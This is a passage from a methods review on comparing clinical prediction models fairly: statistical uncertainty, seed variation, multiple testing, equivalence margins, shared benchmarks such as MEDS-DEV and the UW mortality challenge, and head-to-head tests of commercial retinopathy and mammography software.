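The main weakness is that papers don't report how often two methods are right about the same images. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median for five networks on 12 other imaging tasks. When a paper's accuracies made 67% impossible, they used the nearest possible value.

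In the 500-patient example, two models with accuracies of 86% and 85% must both be right at least 71% of the time, so the method would assume 71%. This assumption raises the estimated probability of a false claim from 25% to 34%, but it is unrealistic because it implies the models are never both wrong, and some images are hard for every model. The method therefore probably overstates the probability of a false claim for pairs of accurate classifiers. But if both models were right 83% of the time, the upper quartile in the 12 tasks, the probability would still be 16%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated their analysis with both quartiles and reached the same overall conclusion.

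Other omissions make the estimates too low. The calculation accounts only for chance in the test images, not for any advantage from choosing the best of several runs or testing repeatedly on the same images. The 86% figure also comes from only 43 papers. Still, a typical lead of 0.01 on a typical test set of 500 images is weak evidence. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting such a lead would take at least eight times as many images.

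No comparable audit of health-record models seems to exist, and the imaging percentages can't be assumed to apply to them. Health-record studies often have thousands of test patients, but may have only a few hundred cases. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from reviews cited by Riley and colleagues, which show that many external validation studies are too small.

### Chance during training

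DeLong's method and the paired bootstrap treat both models as fixed, which suits a hospital choosing between two products. A comparison of modelling methods must also account for random variation in training.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, measured how chance in training and testing affects the AUROC of a logistic regression that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They trained the model on 1,231 patients, 99 of whom died, and tested it on 1,717, 95 of whom died. The AUROC was 0.780. The interval around it was 0.732 to 0.828 when it accounted only for chance in the test patients, and 0.718 to 0.842 when it also accounted for chance in training.

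Training accounted for 36% of the total variance in AUROC but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. Testing on more patients would therefore considerably reduce the uncertainty about how well this model ranks patients, but would reduce the uncertainty about its calibration much less.

Neural networks add another source of chance, the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order in which the training patients are presented. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues trained each of their models ten times on identical data, changing only the seed. The ranking of patients by predicted risk changed between runs, even though the AUROC and AUPRC barely did. For diabetes admissions, the average rank correlation between two runs was 0.59 for the neural network and 0.91 for logistic regression. They tested averaging the outputs of several networks on one task, predicting emergency admissions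 of any kind, and it made the ranking more stable.

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) found that, among the tree-based methods, random forests varied least with the seed, perhaps because a forest averages many trees.

The random seed used in training can matter more when conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes two networks for predicting kidney injury that differed only in their seed. When researchers altered the time of day and the laboratory orders in the records, both networks changed some decisions, but for mostly different patients.

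Many papers report an average over several seeds with a "plus or minus" figure. This figure measures only how much results vary between training runs, and leaves out the chance involved in which patients ended up in the test set. If the test set has only 100 deaths, a network's AUROC might vary by just 0.002 across 50 seeds but still be uncertain by 0.04, and adding seeds will not reduce that uncertainty.

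Repeating the random split between training and test patients shows some of the variation that comes from which patients are used to train the model and which to test it. But the scores are not independent, because the splits reuse patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their patients, so treating the ten scores as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

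A fuller test is to redraw the training patients, retrain both methods with new seeds, and score them on the same redrawn test patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that each new version of a model needs only one redrawn test set, so scoring takes little computation. Retraining takes much more, and a team may be able to run only a few seeds for a large network.

### Picking the best of many models

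A comparison of ten models involves 45 pairs. Suppose all ten are equally good and a researcher tests each pair at the usual 5% level. The highest-scoring model will "significantly" beat the lowest-scoring one in about 60% of such studies. This happens even though each test is sound on its own, because the researcher picked the pair after seeing the scores.

*Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models to predict 30-day mortality post-hip fracture surgery?* used DeLong's test on every pair of its models without adjusting for the number of tests. The paper discloses this and says the results should be interpreted with that in mind.

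The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a p-value would have to be below about 0.001 to count as significant. A less strict approach limits the expected share of significant findings that are false. André and colleagues used it for the 3,078 tests in their study.

These corrections help to decide whether a lead is real, but the winning model's score will still be too high on average, like the best of 20 runs in the earlier example, unless the team tests that model again on other patients. If no other patients are available, the team can at least account for the selection by picking the best model afresh in each bootstrap sample. If a model wins in only 40% of the samples, the evidence that it is the best is weak, even if its score is high.

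Testing many tasks creates the same problem. If two equally good models are compared on 20 independent tasks, the chance of at least one significant difference is 64%. Counting wins across all the tasks avoids focusing on one lucky result, and 15 wins out of 20 would be fairly unusual for equal models (p = 0.04). But clinical tasks are rarely independent. Death in hospital and death within 30 days involve mostly the same deaths, so a model that happens to rank those patients well can win both tasks through the same luck. Resampling the patients and rescoring every task on the same resample accounts for this overlap.

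### When no difference appears

When a test finds no significant difference between two models, papers often conclude that the models perform equally well. That would be a mistake in the 500-patient example, because the interval of −0.02 to 0.04 includes both zero and a difference of 0.03, which might matter to a hospital.

To show that two models are equivalent, researchers must first decide how large a gap would matter. The whole interval must then fall inside that margin. With a margin of 0.02 in accuracy, results could lead to four different conclusions:

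| Gap | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | −0.019 to 0.039 | Undecided |
| 0.003 | −0.006 to 0.012 | Equivalent for practical purposes |
| 0.010 | 0.003 to 0.017 | A is better, but not by enough to matter |
| 0.040 | 0.025 to 0.055 | A is better by enough to matter |

If the models were in fact equally accurate and disagreed on 11% of patients, a study would need about 2,900 patients for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within this margin. A smaller study can easily find "no significant difference" just because it is small.

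The margin applies only to the overall score. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, call models competitive if their average error is within a chosen tolerance of the best, and then examine those models' predictions for individual patients. In one simulation, they trained several types of model 100 times each, on different samples of 500 patients. Every type averaged between 72% and 74% accuracy. But for a patient with a true risk of about 45%, the middle 95% of predictions spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for the larger of two neural networks.

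When only the seed changed, the larger network's predictions for such a patient still spanned about 14 points. Miller and Blume describe the seed's effect as comparable to that of new training data, but by these figures it is less than a third as large. With 5,000 training patients, the spans from new training data fell to 8 points for the regression and 13 to 15 points for the networks.

Such differences do not always affect treatment. In data on real heart-attack patients, the networks' predictions varied most for those at high risk. Most of these patients were far above the treatment threshold of about 7%, so retraining the network usually did not change the treatment decision.

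## Running a shared test of many models

A team that compares its own model with ten others usually has to rebuild the ten, and it may rebuild some of them badly. In a shared test, either the developers enter their own models or a neutral group runs all of them. Every model is tested on the same patients and labels and scored with the same measures. The four common ways to organise a shared test differ mainly in who holds the data.

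| Form of test | Who controls the data | Main costs | How teams can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data with a fixed split | Every team has a copy, including the test outcomes | Preparing the data once | Try many versions on the test patients and report the best, or quietly change the set-up |
| Competition with hidden test outcomes | Teams get the training data and test inputs, organisers keep the test outcomes | Preparing the data and scoring every entry | Use the returned scores to work out the hidden outcomes |
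| Models sent to private data | The hospital keeps everything | Secure computers, practice data and staff time at the hospital | Tune to the returned scores, or use inside knowledge of the hospital's records |
| One definition run at many hospitals | Each hospital keeps its own records | Staff at every hospital to convert records and run models | Report only the hospitals or tasks with good results |

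The Harutyunyan benchmark uses public data, and only about a tenth of the papers that cited it used its exact set-up. Organisers can enforce the rules better if they keep the test outcomes secret. *Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* describes such a competition at the University Health Network in Toronto. Teams received training data with outcomes and sent in predictions for the test patients, but only the organisers knew which of those patients had survived for two years.

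Organisers can score entries cheaply. *Open source and reproducible and inexpensive infrastructure for data challenges and education* describes a competition whose organisers used a 2018 laptop. A script checked that each team had changed only the permitted files, ran the team's training and testing code, and confirmed that all 88 test cases had predictions.

### How scores reveal hidden outcomes

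Suppose a competition has 100 test patients, 40 of whom died, and the organisers return an AUROC for every entry. A team gives the first patient a risk of 1 and everyone else a risk of 0. Ties count as half, so the AUROC will be 0.5125 if that patient died and 0.4917 if not. The team has learned one patient's outcome from one entry, and could learn more from a better-designed entry. Honest teams also fit their models to the test outcomes, more slowly and without meaning to, because they keep the changes that raise their score.

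Organisers can limit the number of entries and make the scores less precise. In the leukaemia competition described in *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis*, teams could enter once a week for 12 weeks. The organisers scored each week's entries on a different random selection of about 75 of the 100 test patients. On one task, the highest AUROC in any week was about 6% higher than the highest in the first week. The final ranking used the same 100 patients, so some of that gain may be specific to those patients rather than a sign of better models.

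A stronger protection is to base the final ranking on patients whose data were not used in the earlier scoring, as the largest competition on hospital records did.

### The patient-mortality challenge

In the "model to data" approach, researchers send their models to a trusted party, which tests them on records the researchers never see. Yan describes it in *A Model-to-data Approach for Building Accurate Machine Learning Algorithms on EHR Data* (2022). Bergquist, Schaffter and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models as a framework for assessing*, used this approach for a challenge at UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system. The task was to predict whether a patient would die within 180 days of their last visit. The challenge drew 345 registrants, and 25 teams from ten countries produced working models.

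Teams debugged their software on synthetic records. UW Medicine then trained and tested the software on real records, using computers without internet access, and returned only the AUROC and AUPRC. Each team could have up to nine entries scored across the three rounds of the first phase. For the final phase, the organisers used new data on patients who visited during 2019.

The abstract puts the training data at over 1.1 million patients, but this seems to be the total for training and testing. In the final phase, 942,381 patients were available for training and 168,708 for testing. About 1.3% of the test patients died (some 2,200 people), which is enough for a precise AUROC. The winning model, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had an AUROC of 0.947 (95% interval 0.942 to 0.951) and an AUPRC of 0.487, compared with about 0.013 for guessing.

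The new patients changed the ranking considerably:

| | First phase | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with valid models | 25 | 15 |
| Teams with an AUROC above 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| Best AUROC | 0.979 | 0.947 |

The AUROC fell by 0.069 on average. The top five teams in the final phase had ranked second, third, eleventh, tenth and seventh in the first. Part of the fall may come from tuning to the earlier test patients, and part from changes in patients and care during the six months between the training data and the new patients. To prepare for such changes, the Wisconsin team gave recent patients more weight in training and chose its settings on the 15% of patients with the latest visits.

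Twelve of the 15 final models used boosted trees, two used logistic regression and one was a neural network. One of the regressions finished in the top five. The presence of only one neural network is weak evidence against them, because each model had ten hours for training and testing on a machine without graphics processors, which large networks usually need.

Accuracy also differed between groups of patients. Every model was more accurate for women than for men, and the models were consistently most accurate for Asian patients. Some were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients, and others the reverse. Case mix could explain why all the models were more accurate for one group. It can't easily explain why models tested on the same patients differed in which group they predicted more accurately, so that difference must come from the models or from chance.

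The challenge based its prediction times on each patient's last visit, which can be identified only in hindsight. The backward method in the NYU study of palliative care has a similar problem. The most important inputs included do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care, so many of the models were identifying patients whom staff already expected to die. The organisers also acknowledged that a prediction of death from any cause is too unspecific to act on.

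A hospital that has built such a system can reuse it for later challenges. *A Continuously Benchmarked and Crowdsourced Challenge for Rapid Development and Evaluation* describes one in which 482 participants predicted COVID-19 diagnoses and hospital admissions from regularly updated records. When new patients keep arriving, organisers can test a model on people who were not yet ill when the team submitted it. This addresses the problem of repeated testing better than limiting entries does, although the results still come from one health system.

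### MEDS and ACES: the same task at every hospital

Testing a model at many hospitals requires software that can run on all of their records. One solution is a common data format for a particular kind of care. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* describes one for intensive care. The researchers trained boosted trees at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, using 30 predictors they had chosen in advance, and tested the finished model on data from elsewhere.

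The Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS) is more general. It treats nearly everything in a record as an event that happened to a patient at a certain time, according to MEDS's *Medical Event Data Standard*, the project's description of the format. An invented patient's record might look like this:

| Patient | Time | Code | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 3 March, 14:00 | Admission | |
| 1041 | 3 March, 14:20 | Heart rate | 112 |
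| 1041 | 3 March, 15:05 | Lactate | 3.1 |
| 1041 | 9 March, 02:10 | Death | |

MEDS lets each hospital keep its own codes. One may record heart rate under "HR" and another under a numeric code, but the same software can train a model at each hospital to learn what the local codes predict. But a model trained at the first hospital would not work with the second hospital's codes, so MEDS is much better suited to sharing training methods than finished models.

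Tasks need more agreement, because the software must know which events are admissions and deaths. In *ACES*, a task definition has two parts. Each hospital writes its own list of "predicates", which state which local codes mean admission, discharge or death. The criteria, such as the time windows and exclusions, are the same everywhere. An example in *ACES* defines death in hospital as follows:

1. Start from each admission.
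2. Give the model everything recorded up to 24 hours after admission, and require at least five events.
3. Exclude the admission if the patient dies or leaves within 48 hours.
4. Find the next discharge or death after that. The label is 1 for a death and 0 for a discharge.

Patient 1041 would need two more events by 14:00 on 4 March to qualify. She was still in hospital at 14:00 on 5 March, and the next of these two events was her death, so her label would be 1.

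A shared definition is unambiguous, but it can still contain bad choices. This one sets the prediction at 24 hours and excludes everyone who dies or goes home during the following day, which nobody could know when making the prediction. Every hospital that ran the definition would exclude patients in the same way, although anyone could see the rule in the file and object.

The local list can also be wrong. Suppose a hospital records some deaths as discharges to "mortuary", and its list counts every discharge as survival. Those patients would get the label 0. Researchers elsewhere would see a low death rate and poor scores but couldn't check the records to find out why. Hospitals should therefore publish the list, the number of patients left after each exclusion and the outcome's frequency along with the AUROC.

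### MEDS-DEV and its use in 2026

MEDS-DEV combines the format and the task definitions into a benchmark. A contributor supplies the code and instructions for training a model from scratch. Someone with access to a hospital's records then converts the records to MEDS, extracts the task with ACES, trains the model and scores it on held-out patients. The results can go into a public record without any patient data leaving the hospital. A contributor can also add a task before anyone has run it, so that others can criticise the definition.

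According to the MEDS instructions, the benchmark currently accepts only yes-or-no outcomes and uses AUROC as its main measure. It tests methods rather than finished models, so a hospital can't use it to decide which product to buy. Hospitals will submit results at different times, so two models may have scores from different sets of hospitals and tasks. Comparing their averages would repeat the mistake of comparing results from separate papers. A fair ranking needs to use only the hospitals and tasks on which both models were tested.

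Use of the format is growing. *MEDS*, the description of a 2025 tutorial, reported use at over 15 institutions in 8 countries. By May 2026, that had risen to 21 institutions in 12 countries, according to *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework to Accelerate Health AI Research*, an announcement from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics (DBMI). The announcement also reports 27 papers and preprints, 17 datasets or dataset formats and 12 training algorithms. McDermott (2026), in *MEDS & OHDSI*, lists ready-made converters for nine sources, including MIMIC-IV, eICU and OMOP, a format in which many hospitals already store their research data.

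These figures cover MEDS as a whole, so they are weak evidence about MEDS-DEV, which needs hospitals to run each other's models. A copy of the results page from March 2026 carried a warning that the MEDS benchmark was a work in progress and that its results were not final. Two months later, McDermott still said the project needed a pool of researchers willing to train other people's models on their own data.

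Published work so far has mostly used the tools in one place. Pang and colleagues used MEDS and ACES for their 14 tasks at Columbia. Pollet and McDermott ran their 12 models through the MEDS-DEV interface themselves, on two public databases. Their study shows that one interface can handle very different models. It doesn't test whether people at twenty hospitals with different computers and record systems can run the same recipe correctly, which is harder.

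### Testing commercial products on the same patients

Hospitals that buy a model need a comparison of finished products, whose makers have less reason to cooperate. The best-studied example is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and trained graders decide whom to refer to a specialist. Several products can do part of this work.

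Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, tested seven algorithms on American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. The largest test so far is from London, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, which appeared in 2025. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a smaller one in Tanzania. Most companies stayed out of all three:

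| | Lee and colleagues | Rudnicka and colleagues | International Centre for Eye Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached or identified | 23 companies | 25 vendors | 26 systems |
| Took part | 5 companies, with 7 algorithms | 8 vendors | 4 systems |
| Results by name | No | Yes | Yes |
| People | 23,724 | 126,365 | 689 |
| Reference standard | Original human grades, with specialists regrading a sample | Final grade after up to three human graders | Graders from the English programme |

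Lee and colleagues had agreed with the companies beforehand not to reveal which algorithm belonged to which company. Compared with the original human grades, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and their specificity (the share of people without the disease whom they correctly cleared) from 60% to 84%. The human grades contained errors too, so three eye specialists regraded 735 screening visits without seeing the original grades. Against the specialists' grades, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. All but one of the algorithms were significantly worse than the original graders on at least one measure.

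Another algorithm found only 74% of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, while the human graders missed none in the images clear enough to grade. A hospital using this product could not have learned that from the paper. Every algorithm in the test already had regulatory approval or was in use in clinics somewhere.

### The English eye-screening test

Rudnicka and colleagues gave the vendors 15 months to submit their software and ran all of it in one secure environment. They tested it on 1.2 million images from all consecutive screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had trained on these images or could see the human grades. Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 24,479 had "referable" disease, which in England means moderate or worse retinopathy, or damage to the central part of the retina (maculopathy).

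| Product | Referable disease found | False positives | Visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

EyeArt was better than Eyecheckup because it found more disease and raised fewer false alarms, and MONA was better than Retmarker for the same reason. For other pairs, the choice depends on the cost of a human grading. Using EyeArt instead of MONA would find about 3,400 more referable cases in these two years but leave about 52,000 more visits for the graders, or 15 for every extra case. Using NEC instead of EyeArt would find only about 120 more cases and leave another 50,000 visits, or roughly 400 for every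 extra case. Six of the eight products also have a second approved threshold, so the differences in the table partly reflect which threshold each vendor chose.

Only Remidio met both English standards for human graders, a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. But the specificity standard is meant to prevent unnecessary hospital visits, and Rudnicka and colleagues want the software to decide only which images a human should look at. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of a grader's time, so a product can produce many of them and still save money.

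All eight products did well on the more serious disease, detecting between 96.7% and 99.8% of moderate-to-severe cases and between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative ones. Most of the difference between products came from mild retinopathy with maculopathy, where human graders also disagree more. Some products' detection rates also varied with patients' age. MONA, for example, detected 90% of referable disease in people under 30 but 76% in those aged 75 or above, perhaps because cataracts and small pupils make the photographs less clear.

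The reference standard slightly favours the human graders. A second grader checked every image set in which the first had seen retinopathy, but only 10% of those in which the first had seen none. If the first grader missed a case and nobody checked it, a product that correctly detected it was scored as giving a false positive.

### Why the two retinopathy tests disagree

The definition of a positive case can by itself explain much of the difference between the sensitivities in London (84% to 99%) and those in the American test (51% to 86%), so the higher figures in London don't show that the products improved. Lee and colleagues counted any retinopathy as a positive case, however mild, because American veterans are referred for any retinopathy. In England, mild retinopathy without maculopathy is not referable, and the products flagged between 44% and 97% of people who had it. Counting these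 people as cases would lower the range in London to about 59% to 97%.

Following the same products from one test to the other would be a better way to look for progress. Eyenuk (which makes EyeArt), Retmarker and OphtAI took part in both, but the American results are anonymous, so nobody outside that study can tell which results belong to which company.

The low participation probably makes the products on the market look better than they are. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some vendors may have declined because they feared poor results, and that those who accepted may have developed their software on similar populations. A health service could avoid this problem by making participation a condition of its contracts.

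A small test can expose a very poor algorithm but can't rank the good ones. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested far more algorithms than either large study, but on only 156 patients. If half of them had referable disease, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about plus or minus 7 percentage points, and there are 210 pairs of algorithms to compare. Rudnicka and colleagues chose their sample of about 200,000 visits to measure the detection of proliferative disease precisely in each of the three main ethnic groups.

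### Mammograms and early-warning scores

Breast screening allows a stronger reference standard, because a later diagnosis can show that a cancer was present at screening. *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Independent Assessment of Screening Mammograms* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) tested three products on mammograms from 8,805 Swedish women, 739 of whom had a cancer diagnosis at screening or within the following 12 months. The products' AUROCs were 0.956, 0.922 and 0.920. With thresholds set to match the radiologists' specificity, the best product found 82% of the cancers and the other two found 67%, while the first radiologist to read each image found 77%. The paper calls the products AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3, so a hospital cannot tell from it which product performed best.

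Relying on later diagnoses also misses some cases. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a 2026 study from two British screening sites, tested whether algorithms could predict cancers that appear after a clear mammogram. It could count only cancers that caused symptoms before the next screening round. An extra scan might have found others earlier, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. The study also excluded non-standard examinations, such as those of women with implants, because none of the algorithms could process them. A test should report how many such patients it leaves out, since hospitals have to screen them too.

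Edelson and colleagues compared six named early-warning scores on 362,926 ward stays in the Yale New Haven hospitals. The outcome was transfer to intensive care or death within 24 hours, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of an image, although doctors decide on the transfers. eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC, well ahead of the others. Two free points charts, NEWS and its revised version NEWS2, scored 0.829 and 0.831, higher than Epic's commercial Deterioration Index at 0.808. The Rothman Index scored 0.828, and MEWS, an older points chart, scored 0.757.

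But Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, which performed best, so the study was not an independent test of that product. This is less of a concern for the comparison between NEWS and the Epic index, because neither was theirs. Rudnicka and colleagues, by contrast, say they have no commercial interest in any of the algorithms they tested.

### Protocols and reporting guidelines

A large test still leaves many choices that can favour one model, such as the threshold, the main measure and what to do when a product can't read an image. A protocol should settle these choices before anyone knows which model they would favour. In the Toronto competition, the organisers published the measures and the ranking rule, including how they would break ties, and revised them in response to the teams' comments. Rudnicka and colleagues published their methods separately and decided beforehand how large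 a difference in precision between ethnic groups would be acceptable.

The rule for unreadable images shows why the rules should be chosen before the results are seen. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a technical failure as a positive result, because a human would then have to look at the images. This is sensible for a screening programme, but if they had left such visits out, a product that often fails would have had fewer false alarms. If they had chosen the rule after seeing the results, a vendor could reasonably have complained.

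TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a guideline with a 27-item checklist of what papers on prediction models should report, whether the models use regression or machine learning. It covers the eligibility rules, the definition of the outcome, the handling of missing data, the number of patients with the outcome, and whether a protocol and the code are available. Most of the cohorts that Johnson and colleagues failed to rebuild would have been much easier to reproduce with this information.

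PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the checklist that Andaur Navarro and colleagues used in their audit. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. A paper can report every item in TRIPOD+AI and still do badly on PROBAST+AI, for example if it states that the researchers chose the predictors using the test patients.

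Most questions in both guidelines concern a single model. A paper can answer them well for its own model and still give the model it is compared with fewer inputs or no tuning. Readers of a comparison therefore also need checks like the five Christodoulou and colleagues used for comparisons of machine learning with regression.

### From a good score to a benefit for patients

*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that most evidence on AI for retinal images comes from accuracy studies and that few trials have measured patient outcomes. The London test was retrospective, so the software's output did not affect any patient's care.

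Its data do show that accuracy and harm can be only loosely related. Among 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, Rudnicka and colleagues checked what had happened to those each product missed. Depending on the product, only 5 to 24 of the missed cases had needed an urgent referral for retinopathy, and another 6 to 56 had gone to an eye department for it less urgently. Most of the others only had further photographs within one to six months. A gap of 15 percentage points in sensitivity may therefore amount to a few dozen hospital referrals over two years.

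A warning score prevents a death only if it gives a timely warning about a patient staff were not already worried about, doctors change the treatment, and the new treatment works. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 ward patients would die under usual care, and a model gives a timely warning for 80 of them. Staff are already worried about 50 of the 80. Doctors change the treatment for half of the remaining 30, and the new treatment saves three of these 15 patients. The death rate falls from 10% to 9.7%, and a trial would need about 155,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

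A better model that warned of 84 deaths instead of 80 would, at the same rates, save 3.15 patients per 1,000 instead of 3. The difference is one more life for every 6,700 patients, which is far too small for any realistic trial to detect. This estimate also assumes that a warning is as likely to save the four extra patients as the other 80. If the extra warnings are for patients whom staff already know to be dying, as was probably the case for many models in the mortality challenge, the better model will save no additional lives.

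Trials can therefore show whether using a model is better than usual care, but they can rarely show which of two good models is better. Hospitals can study the steps between a model's warning and the patient's outcome with far fewer patients. During a silent test, they can count how often each model gives a warning before staff suspect a problem. Once a model is in use, they can record how often its warnings change treatment.
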